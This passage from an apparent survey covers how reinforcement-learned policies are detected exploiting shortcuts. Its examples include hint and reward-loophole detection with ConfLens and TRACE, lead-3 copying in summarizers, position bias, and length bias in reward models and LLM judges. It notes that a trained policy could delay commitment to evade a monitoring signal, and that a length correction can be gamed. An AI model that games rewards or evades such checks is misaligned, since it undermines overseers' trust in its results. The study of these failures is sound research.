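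TRACE needs a way to score each early answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement with ConfLens, which measures how firmly the model has settled on an answer, right or wrong. After each reasoning step, ConfLens calculates the entropy of the model's predictions at the point where a final answer would begin. Low entropy means the model has already narrowed its choice to a few outputs. The area under the resulting confidence curve is large when the model settles on an answer early.

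Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on three kinds of shortcut. In mathematics, the prompt stated that a professor believed a certain answer, the prompt hid the answer in the question's number, or the reward program accepted any answer divisible by 5. They used similar shortcuts for code. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or loophole in place but failed without it. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the method flags, and a perfect score is 1.

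| | Model reading the reasoning | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, hidden hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, reward loophole | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, stated hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, hidden hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, reward loophole | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

ConfLens and TRACE both worked well on the mathematics shortcuts that the model had learned in training. On stated hints in code, neither did noticeably better than a model reading the reasoning. If half the responses were shortcuts, flagging every response would score 0.67, so the code results are poor. ConfLens took 0.35 seconds per mathematics response, compared with 3.82 for TRACE.

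Both methods look for shortcuts that need less reasoning than the task does, so they may miss a rule that takes several steps to apply. They may also flag a model that answers an easy question immediately without using a shortcut. In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used only difficult questions, so those results provide little evidence about this kind of false alarm. Running the starting model on the same questions would show which ones it also answers early. On hard questions, a model may pass with the hint and fail without it by chance, so some of the shortcut labels may be wrong.

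Zhang and colleagues also propose adding the ConfLens signal to reward models. A policy trained on such a reward could learn to delay its commitment while still using the shortcut, and the investigator would then need a different signal to check it. Neither method helps with a summarizer that writes no reasoning before its summary.

### Whether outputs depend on the input

Mutual information measures how much knowing the input X tells an observer about the output Y:

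I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of outputs across all inputs, and H(Y|X) is the average entropy of outputs for a single input. With eight equally likely inputs, the mutual information is 3 bits if the policy gives each input a different fixed output, and zero if it always gives the same output.

For a language model, the investigator can estimate this by sampling one output yᵢ for each of N inputs and checking how much more probable it is under its own input than under all the inputs on average:

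(1/N) Σᵢ log { p(yᵢ|xᵢ) / [(1/N) Σⱼ p(yᵢ|xⱼ)] }

The estimate cannot exceed log N, so a small sample may understate a strong dependence.

A low value suggests a rule that ignores the input, such as a constant answer. A high value doesn't rule out collapse, because a policy that copies an article's first three sentences still depends heavily on its input. To test for that rule, the investigator can keep the first three sentences and replace the rest with text from other articles. If the policy gives the original summary about the same probability as before, it is probably using only the opening. These mixed articles are unnatural, so the test needs the same controls as other edited inputs.

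Researchers can also remove the useful content from the training inputs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. When the prompts included an instruction to solve a math problem, but no problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in 500 steps. Training on the random tokens without the instruction had a sharply different result. Shao and colleagues had found little benefit from random rewards in OLMo-2 models, so the effect can vary between versions of the same model. An investigator who wants to credit a gain to the training questions therefore needs a control run with meaningless questions, starting from the same checkpoint as the main run.

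## Summarization: opening sentences and copied text

Reporters usually put the main facts first, so the opening sentences of a news article are often a fair summary of it. This makes lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, a strong baseline for news. A policy can also score well by copying whole sentences from anywhere in the text. The two strategies often produce the same summary, but an investigator needs to test for them separately, as OpenAI's 2019 work with GPT-2 shows.

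### The copying model of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and trained it on two datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and TL;DR. TL;DR consists of Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. The model read up to 500 tokens of a text and wrote up to 75. Each main model used 60,000 human comparisons. Throughout training, the researchers collected these comparisons, often on the policy's latest outputs, and retrained the reward model 19 times. The policy never received the human-written summaries.

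By the end, the policy copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news and 71% on Reddit posts. Three raters then judged each pair of summaries for 1,024 texts from each dataset, and the majority decided the winner.

| Comparison | CNN/Daily Mail | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Policy against human references | 84% to 16% | 96% to 4% |
| Policy against GPT-2 fine-tuned on example summaries | 80% to 20% | 97% to 3% |
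| Policy against lead-3 | 40% to 60% | 45% to 55% |
| Lead-3 against human references | 89% to 11% | 97% to 3% |

The raters liked lead-3 at least as much as the policy, and lead-3 beat the human references by even wider margins than the policy did, so the first two rows are weak evidence that the policy summarized better than people do. The evidence that the policy lost to lead-3 is weaker than the evidence that it failed to win. On TL;DR, the policy trained on 60,000 comparisons also lost 40% to 60% to one trained on 30,000, which the researchers attributed to noise, so gaps of this size may not mean much. Lead-3 also had higher average ROUGE scores, at 31.6 against 28.7 on news and 11.8 against 11.2 on Reddit posts. The policy therefore met the first test for collapse, since a simple rule scored about as well.

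### Why the policy was not lead-3

The second test checks whether the policy's outputs match the rule's. Ziegler and colleagues looked for texts that open with a preamble, where copying the first words would be a poor strategy. In TL;DR, these were posts beginning with a word such as "hi", "hello" or "okay". In CNN/Daily Mail, they were articles with a colon in the first three words, such as one that opens "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown". The researchers then counted how often a summary began with the same three words as its source.

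| Summaries that begin with the source's first three words | News, all | News, with preamble | Reddit, all | Reddit, with preamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 10.4% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Trained policy | 77.6% | 1.4% | 28.3% | 0.2% |
| Human references | 5.1% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |

Lead-3 would score 100% in every column. The policy copied the opening of most news articles but almost never copied a preamble, so it was copying without following lead-3. The preamble items were unedited, so strange text can't explain the result. However, only 297 of them were news articles, so 1.4% is about four articles. The Reddit figures are based on 3,762 posts with preambles. They also show a difference on ordinary posts, where the policy copied most of its sentences but usually didn't start at the beginning.

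The untuned model also skipped preambles, so skipping them does not show that fine-tuning improved the policy's understanding. Ziegler and colleagues therefore could not establish that their reward model had learned to do more than reward copying. The policy may have inherited the tendency to start after the preamble from GPT-2 and learned only to copy from there.

A slightly longer rule also fits the news results: "Drop any label or greeting, then copy the next three sentences." It takes only a few lines of code and would pass the preamble test. It fits the Reddit results badly, because it would copy the opening of any post that has no preamble. An investigator repeating this test should run this rule as a separate baseline and compare complete summaries, since matching three words is little evidence that the rest matches.

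### Two explanations for the copying

The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset for statements that the source did not support.

| Accurate summaries, of 30 | CNN/Daily Mail | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 6 | 6 |
| Fine-tuned on example summaries | 19 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned on examples, then on human comparisons | 20 | 11 |
| Fine-tuned on human comparisons only | 29 | 26 |

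These counts fit Ziegler and colleagues' first explanation, that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The models that paraphrased more did it badly, often swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together.

However, OpenAI reports that the researchers read the human references and found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message, so accuracy doesn't explain why raters rejected them so often. The researchers' second explanation is that raters used copying as a quick check. Quality control was difficult because labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, and bad labels could enter training before anyone noticed them. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the raters 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

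The model trained first on examples and then on human comparisons copied only 30% of its sentences on news and 6% on Reddit posts, and it had the highest ROUGE of the GPT-2 models on both datasets. Raters still preferred the pure copier, by 74% to 26% and 80% to 20% respectively. Both of these explanations predict that result, because the copier was also more accurate. Telling the explanations apart would require summaries that are accurate without being copied. The references were supposed to meet both conditions, but OpenAI's next study found that many of the news references did not meet them.

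### What changed in 2020

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues changed how they collected data. They sent raters comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches, which left time to check the labels. They trained the raters with detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and monitored agreement. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of a subset of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Each comparison had two options instead of the four used in 2019, so chance agreement was 50% and the percentages are not directly comparable with the 2019 results.

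The researchers trained only on TL;DR because simple copying baselines were too strong on CNN/Daily Mail. A model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the human references in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from example summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model won about 65% of comparisons, even after a correction for its longer summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by finding the longest series of two-word sequences that occurred in the same order in the source and the summary, then dividing its length by the number of all two-word sequences in the summary.

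| Overlap with the source, 6.7-billion-parameter models | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 61.4% | 76.2% |
| Fine-tuned on Reddit examples | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| Then trained on human comparisons | 46.0% | 51.2% |

Human feedback no longer made this model copy more, but it still had that effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter version, raising overlap by 4.3 points on Reddit posts and 5.3 points on news. The overlap measure counts scattered short matches, so these figures can't be compared with the 98% of sentences copied in 2019.

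Better labelling was only one of several changes. The 2020 models were also larger, and they learned from example summaries before any reinforcement learning. In the 2019 study, adding that first step alone was accompanied by a fall in sentence copying from 98% to 30% on news and from 71% to 6% on Reddit posts. No run in either study changed only the labelling, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

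There is stronger evidence that the raters' judgments had changed. In 2019, raters preferred lead-3 to the human references on 97% of Reddit posts. In 2020, simple copying baselines did poorly on the same dataset, although the researchers had filtered out unsuitable posts and very short or long references. In one set of comparisons from 2020, raters chose the summary that copied more 58% of the time, not far above chance. The researchers themselves chose it 62% of the time, so a mild preference for copying does not by itself show that raters were cutting corners.

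On news, lead-3 still averaged a higher rating than the references, 6.23 against 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Its summaries were about 50% longer, and correcting for length reduced its estimated rating to 5.68. Stiennon and colleagues then read 143 of the comparisons and found 20 in which lead-3 had won by at least three points. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were "highlights" from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline, but the dataset omits the headlines. Careful raters therefore had good reasons to rate some references low. This weakens the 2019 inference that raters who rejected the news references must have been using a shortcut, though it doesn't explain the Reddit results.

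### Extractors in six kinds of text

An extractive summarizer copies by design because it can only select sentences from the source. The question is whether it selects anything better than the opening. Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé tested this in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization* (2018), using neural networks that decide whether to include each sentence in the summary. They combined three ways of representing a sentence with four ways of choosing among sentences, and trained each of the twelve combinations with five random seeds.

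The six datasets were three news collections, personal stories from Reddit, transcripts of office meetings, and medical articles from PubMed. The lead baseline took the opening words of each document, up to the same limit as the extractors, such as 100 words for news. The oracle greedily added sentences to raise its overlap with the reference summary. The scores below are ROUGE-2 recall, the percentage of the reference's two-word sequences that also occur in the summary. The last column shows the headroom share, the fraction of the gap between the lead and oracle scores that the best extractor closed.

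| Dataset | Lead | Best extractor | Oracle | Headroom share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 24.4 | 25.6 | 36.2 | 10% |
| DUC 2002 (news) | 21.5 | 23.1 | 31.8 | 16% |
| New York Times | 32.3 | 35.9 | 48.9 | 22% |
| Reddit stories | 10.9 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 51% |
| PubMed | 9.3 | 17.7 | 25.0 | 54% |
| Meetings | 2.0 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 61% |

The shares are slightly too high because each uses whichever of the twelve systems did best on the test set. Those for Reddit stories and meetings are also imprecise because they rest on only 48 and 20 test documents. But the contrast between CNN/Daily Mail and PubMed, whose test sets each contain thousands of documents, is too large to dismiss. The same kinds of network barely improved on the opening of a news article but closed more than half the gap on medical articles, so their design can't be the whole reason for the poor result on news.

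Kedzie and colleagues ran two further experiments to test what the extractors had learned. In the first, they blanked out all words of one type, such as nouns, in both training and test documents. Altering both avoids the usual objection that unnatural test inputs differ from the training data. In the second, they shuffled the sentences of the training documents and tested on documents in their normal order.

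| Change in ROUGE-2 recall | Nouns removed | Trained on shuffled documents |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | −0.1 | −3.9 |
| DUC 2002 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| New York Times | −0.4 | −10.1 |
| Reddit stories | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| PubMed | −1.3 | −2.8 |
| Meetings | −1.7 | +0.5 |

Removing the nouns from a news extractor's input took away most of the names of people, places and things in the story but hardly changed its score. Shuffling the sentences during training lowered scores far more. On CNN/Daily Mail, the extractor trained on shuffled text scored 21.7, worse than taking the lead. On PubMed, the shuffled version fell to 14.9 but remained well above the lead's 9.3, so it still closed 36% of the gap. The medical extractor had also learned something from sentence order, but it kept most of its advantage over the lead without it.

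The outputs also suggest that extractors rely on opening sentences. On CNN/Daily Mail, 58% of the sentences that one extractor selected were also in the lead summary. After training on shuffled documents, this fell to 35.2%. Two extractors of different designs shared 87.8% of their selected sentences. Important material also appeared later in the articles, since 28.3% of the sentences the oracle chose for training came from the second half.

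The news extractors departed from the lead in one consistent way, by skipping quotations. Colorful quotations rarely belong in a summary, but the extractors often kept the attribution that followed, such as "Gil Clark of the National Hurricane Center said Thursday", which is useless without the quotation. Kedzie and colleagues think the presence of quotes probably triggered the skipping. A rule that takes the lead but skips quotations would reproduce this behavior, just as a rule that skips preambles reproduces much of what GPT-2 did on news.

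### Reordering the articles

Shuffling sentences removes the position cue, but it also breaks the links between neighboring sentences. To see which loss mattered, Grenander and colleagues reordered the sentences in several ways. Their model was BanditSum, an extractive summarizer trained by reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward. They trained one copy on each version of CNN/Daily Mail and tested every copy on every version. The table shows average ROUGE scores for four of the five versions. In the last column, a random sentence from another article comes first.

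| | Tested on normal order | Tested on shuffled | Tested on reversed | Tested with foreign first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 rule | 32.7 | 22.8 | 17.9 | 27.7 |
| Trained on normal order | 33.9 | 26.2 | 20.7 | 31.7 |
| Trained on shuffled | 30.9 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| Trained on reversed | 21.4 | 26.3 | 33.6 | 21.6 |
| Trained with foreign first sentence | 33.2 | 26.1 | 20.7 | 33.4 |

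On reversed articles, the normally trained policy lost 13 points and lead-3 lost 15. Two other rows show that reversed articles, though unnatural, could still be summarized, and that the normally trained policy lost points mainly because it drew on the wrong part of the article. The policy trained on reversed articles scored 33.6 on them, nearly as high as the normal policy on normal articles, because it had learned to draw on the end. The policy trained on shuffled articles scored 29.8 on reversed ones without having learned any fixed position.

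The foreign sentence lowered lead-3's score by five points but the policy's by only two. The policy was following position closely, but it must also have had some ability to recognize a sentence that did not belong.

The table also shows why the models learned to rely on the lead. A policy trained only on shuffled articles had to judge sentences by content, and it scored 30.9 on normal articles, below lead-3. For this generation of models, copying the first three sentences earned more reward than judging by content alone, and combining a strong preference for the opening with a little knowledge of content earned the most.

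On the final test set, 69.9% of BanditSum's selections came from the lead, compared with 27.2% of the oracle's, so the policy used the opening far more than the task required. BanditSum closed about 10% of the gap between lead-3 and the oracle. Kedzie and colleagues' extractors closed a similar share on the same news source, measured with a different score.

### Articles whose important content comes late

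Agreement and average scores still combine easy articles with hard ones. Grenander and colleagues separate the two with three sets of 100 articles, grouped by where the oracle's sentences appear.

| Average ROUGE | Early content | Middle | Late content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 46.2 | 30.9 | 20.2 |
| BanditSum | 43.1 | 32.7 | 21.6 |
| BanditSum with auxiliary loss | 42.6 | 33.1 | 22.0 |
| Oracle | 50.5 | 47.9 | 42.2 |

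On late-content articles, BanditSum scored about half as high as the oracle and 1.4 points higher than lead-3. It failed where the rule failed, as the third test for collapse requires. On early-content articles it scored lower than lead-3, so it sometimes chose later sentences when it should have kept the opening ones. BanditSum was therefore close to collapse but did not copy the rule exactly.

The auxiliary loss in the third row was an attempt at repair. By the end of ordinary training, BanditSum gave nearly every sentence a score close to 0 or 1, so it rarely tried alternatives. Grenander and colleagues calculated how much each sentence on its own overlapped with the reference and turned these values into target shares:

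target share of sentence i = rᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼ

Here rᵢ is the sentence's average ROUGE score. The added loss is the KL divergence between these targets and the policy's distribution over sentences. If three sentences score 30, 20 and 10, their targets are 50%, 33% and 17%, and the loss penalizes the policy for putting all its probability on the first.

The loss lowered overlap with the lead from 69.9% to 65.1% and raised average ROUGE by 0.15 points, a small but statistically significant gain. It gained 0.3 points on late-content articles, where the policy had trailed the oracle by more than 20. A simpler penalty that only encouraged varied choices scored slightly higher on those articles, at 22.1, but its overall gain was not significant. Training first on shuffled articles and then on normal ones left overlap with the lead at 70.8%, so the policy quickly returned to the opening sentences once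 position became useful again.

### A summarizer that sees only positions

*Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* tested a version of its summarizer that received the position of each sentence but none of the words. On CNN/Daily Mail, this version reached a single-word ROUGE of 40.1, compared with 41.0 for the full model and 40.3 for lead-3. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite similar scores from earlier work, 40.1 from positions alone and 41.3 for the full model. In both comparisons, adding the article's words raised the score by about one point.

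In the same experiment, models trained only on CNN/Daily Mail did better with position information on that dataset but worse on XSum, a news dataset that favors the opening less. Removing the positions and keeping the words lowered the score on CNN/Daily Mail to 37.8. On XSum, the version without positions scored 18.3, compared with 16.8 for the full model and 16.3 for taking the first sentence.

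Relying on sentence position is reasonable if the model will only summarize news written in the usual way, as the same study accepts. It becomes a problem when people credit the model with more than it does or use it on documents organized differently. To reduce this reliance, the study trained the summarizer to make sentence positions hard for a second network to predict. The XSum score rose to 17.2, which recovered part of the performance lost by relying on position, and the CNN/Daily Mail score fell by only 0.1.

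### Position effects in current models

Those extractors were trained on one collection of news, where they learned to favor the opening. Current language models are trained on many kinds of text and write their own sentences, but most recent studies find that the order of the input still affects what goes into a summary. The effect is small compared with the news extractors' near-total dependence on order.

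Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed, in all six possible orders. Summaries were closer to an article when it came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words and scores a perfect match as 1. Differences between the articles can't explain this, because every article appeared in every position. Position accounted for 4% to 7% of the variation in scores. Scores for second and third place did not differ, and position had no significant effect on a measure of shared wording or one of factual support.

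*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) changed the order of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles given to models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. ROUGE-1 typically changed by less than 0.02, or two points on the 100-point scale used above. The two results are compatible because a summary can adopt the framing of the first article while sharing about as many words with the reference as before. Ma proposes this explanation for the difference between the measures, but a test of one model on one topic can't establish it. An investigator who checks only ROUGE could miss the effect of article order on framing.

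The preference also looks mild within single documents. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the summaries' average similarity to the source ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and from 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle. The beginning scored at least 5% higher in only 4% to 8% of the summaries. Some of this preference may be justified, since openings often introduce the subject.

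Models have more trouble with long documents. Elaraby and Litman measured how many of the important facts in a legal opinion reached the summary. Important arguments are hard to find in these opinions because sentences containing arguments make up under 8% of the text, but two thirds of the reference summaries. The best of eight open models covered about 73% of the facts, against 98% for the references. Coverage was lower when the average position of the important arguments was later, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.21 across models. A correlation of −0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation, so position was a minor cause of the missing facts. On scientific articles, the correlations were mostly indistinguishable from zero, and the best model's coverage came close to that of the references. All eight models date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the figures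 may not describe today's frontier models.

Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025), in *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, asked models to quote the passages that supported their summaries. The untuned models neglected the middle of the documents, although the relevant passages were mostly spread evenly. Fine-tuning on artificial documents with shuffled sections reduced this bias. Shuffling whole sections keeps each one readable, unlike shuffling sentences, but it still limited the improvement in exact quotation. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the share of quoted passages that matched the source word for word rose from 44% before fine-tuning to 78% after training on sections in their normal order, but only to 55% after training on shuffled ones.

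The most encouraging result comes from *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, which concludes that models that reason at length before answering are "nearly immune to position bias". The evidence for this comes from only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. The tasks were multiple-choice questions and questions about sets of 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, so summarization was not tested. On the document questions, moving the answer changed accuracy by an average of 8.0 points for the smallest model without extended reasoning and 2.2 points for GPT-5.2, so larger models had less bias to remove.

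There is some reason to expect the benefit of reasoning to carry over to summarization. The study examined 65 questions on which reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In about two thirds, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or to identify the most relevant one, and a good summarizer has to do both. But a summarizer must also decide what matters without a question to guide it. In the best recent evidence on that decision, Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 picked out the sentences readers had highlighted, even after matching for position and length. They also cite a study in which 13 models' judgments of importance agreed only weakly with people's, but note that it did not control for position or length.

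An investigator could test summarization directly with Ma's six orders by running the same model with extended reasoning on and off and checking whether the first article's advantage disappears. For a policy fine-tuned on news, the test should also include articles whose important content comes late, because training on data where relying on the opening is rewarded may remove a general model's resistance to position effects.

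## Response length as the learned rule

An investigator can test a policy for Lead-3 by matching its output against the exact summary that rule produces. This doesn't work for "write a longer answer", because the rule constrains only length and countless answers satisfy it. Investigators can instead compare answers of similar length, or train a second policy on a reward that depends only on length. Singhal and colleagues did both in 2023. Their models are now out of date, but both methods work with any policy.

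They started from Llama-7B models already fine-tuned on example answers, and trained them against reward models built from three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. For Stack, they used 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies, where the worse reply came from a model prompted to write a bad one, for example with an instruction to be unhelpful. Reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

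### Comparing answers of similar length

The average reward rose too. To find out how much of the increase came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide. Let p and q be a bin's share of the answers before and after training, and r and s the average reward in that bin before and after. The total gain in reward, summed over bins, is

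ΔR = Σ qs − Σ pr

If both models supply the same number of answers, simple algebra splits this gain into two parts:

ΔR = Σ ½(p + q)(s − r) + Σ ½(r + s)(q − p)

The first sum is the non-length reward gain, which averages the improvements within bins, weighting each bin by its share of all answers. The second sum is the gain from moving answers into different bins. Here is an invented example with two bins.

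| | Share before | Share after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Long answers | 20% | 80% | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The average reward rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. Short and long answers each improve by only 0.1, so just 0.1 of the gain (14%) is unrelated to length. The other 0.6 comes from writing long answers more often.

The real results varied widely between datasets. Because of rounding, the shares differ slightly from the ratios of the gains shown.

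| | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Share not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |

The WebGPT figure is the least certain because few of the trained policy's answers were as short as the starting model's, which left little to compare within bins. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, and the WebGPT share was still small at 15.1%. Stack's share may be high partly because its starting answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

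The second sum also includes anything that tends to come with length, such as additional facts. A low share therefore means that the reward rose mainly because answers got longer, but the extra text may still be useful.

### Training on length alone

For the second test, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y) / L − 1|

L is a target length, set to 156 tokens on WebGPT, 120 on RLCD and 250 on Stack. With a target of 156, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens earns 0.5. The formula doesn't depend on the question, so nonsense of the right length would also earn 1. The KL penalty stayed in place in all but one variant.

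The table gives each method's win rate over the starting model on 500 prompts, judged by the same panel of models as before, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The first and last columns repeat earlier results for comparison.

| | Ordinary reward | Length-only reward | Length-only, no KL penalty | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 53% (167) | 48% (141) |
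| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 51% (163) | 52% (117) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 58% (248) | 57% (249) |

The length-only reward produced a win rate within two points of the ordinary reward's on every dataset. Each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the two rewards may differ slightly. Even so, these win rates are no evidence that the policies learned anything about content from the reward models.

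Length-only training must have changed more than the length of the answers. The longest of eight answers was longer than the answers from length-only training on WebGPT and RLCD, so it should have done at least as well if the judges were simply favoring length. Instead, it did 8 points worse on WebGPT and 12 points worse on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Rambling or repetitive text is improbable under the starting model, so the penalty pushes the policy to reach the target length with more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, answers on both datasets became longer and won less often, which fits this explanation.

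The length-only policy is therefore a control run. It is too capable to serve as a heuristic baseline, so another policy that matches its win rate has not necessarily collapsed.

### Why the reward models favored length

Always choosing the longer answer agrees with the preference labels on 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The reward models agreed with the labels on 61.5%, 70% and 80%, so they had learned something besides length. But their scores followed length much more closely than the labels did.

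To find out why, Singhal and colleagues recorded how much higher the reward model scored the preferred answer than the rejected one in each training pair, over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. Its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer. A small number of easy pairs may therefore have taught the model to reward length.

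Changing the reinforcement learning itself helped only to a limited extent. The researchers tried tripling the KL penalty, penalizing length, rescaling the rewards and leaving out long answers. Several runs failed to raise the reward at all, and in the runs that worked, answers were still longer than the starting model's.

Changing the preference data had larger but less consistent effects. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The method succeeded only on Stack, where the correlation was near zero and accuracy was 61.9%. The policy trained on that reward model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's 203, and beat the ordinary policy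 in 57% of comparisons.

This result supports Singhal and colleagues' conclusion that the reward models were the main source of the problem. Another of their experiments also supports it. They trained a reward model to prefer harmless answers, and its scores fell slightly with length. Training a policy on it did not lengthen the answers, so reinforcement learning doesn't produce long answers on its own. But removing the reward model is not enough to prevent the bias. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also raised the average WebGPT answer from 100 tokens to 164.

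### Length-controlled win rates

Judges can also favor long answers, in which case a policy's win rate needs correcting for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The baseline is a version of GPT-4, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail.

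The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = logistic[a + φ tanh(d / σ) + c]

Here a is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and c adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for this model. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. After the regression is fitted, the length term is set to zero and the predictions are averaged over all instructions. If a and c add up to −0.2 and the length term is 0.6, the predicted chance of winning is 60% with the length term and 45% without it.

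After this correction, GPT-4's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was asked for concise or detailed answers. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The correction can be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%, or 12.2% after the researchers limited the size of φ. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out a related weakness that can occur without manipulation. If a model never writes answers of about the baseline's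 length, the regression has to extrapolate how they would have fared.

### When longer answers say more

A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and setting the length term to zero removes that advantage as well. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) separates the amount of information in an answer from qualities such as correctness and consistency. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Asking for more detail raised the win rate. Hu and colleagues also had people compare the answers with ordinary GPT-4 answers.

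| What the prompt asked for | Win rate: people | Win rate: GPT-4 judge | Win rate: judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed answers | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical answers | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

After the correction, the answers that people liked best scored no better than ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. However, people judged the answers at their actual lengths, while the corrected win rate is for a hypothetical comparison at equal lengths. People may also favor length for its own sake. The table therefore shows that the correction removed something people wanted, but not how much of it was real quality.

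Hu and colleagues control for length by comparing each answer with a reference from the same 200-word range. The judge's win rates then came within about one point of human raters' win rates. With this method, DPO raised the win rate of the largest Tülu 2 model by 7.0 points, compared with 8.3 on ordinary AlpacaEval, so most of the gain remained after length matching. The method depends on good references at every length, but a reference stretched to 900 words may be padded.

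Even experts' preferences are hard to separate from length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), lawyers compared legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at different levels of quality, and the better work was usually longer. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker version to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length. They caution against calling all of this bias, because good legal work often has to cover more exceptions and details.

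A fixed length penalty is simpler than a regression, but someone has to decide how much brevity should count. OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench Professional subtracts about 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate below that. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6-sol 67.9 to 62.4 before the adjustment and trails 57.8 to 59.1 after it. The adjustments imply that their answers average about 5,500 and 3,100 characters, respectively. Very short answers can leave out necessary content. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system tested on the same benchmark, reports that the system's answers under 2,000 characters scored worst.

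### Length effects in current reward models

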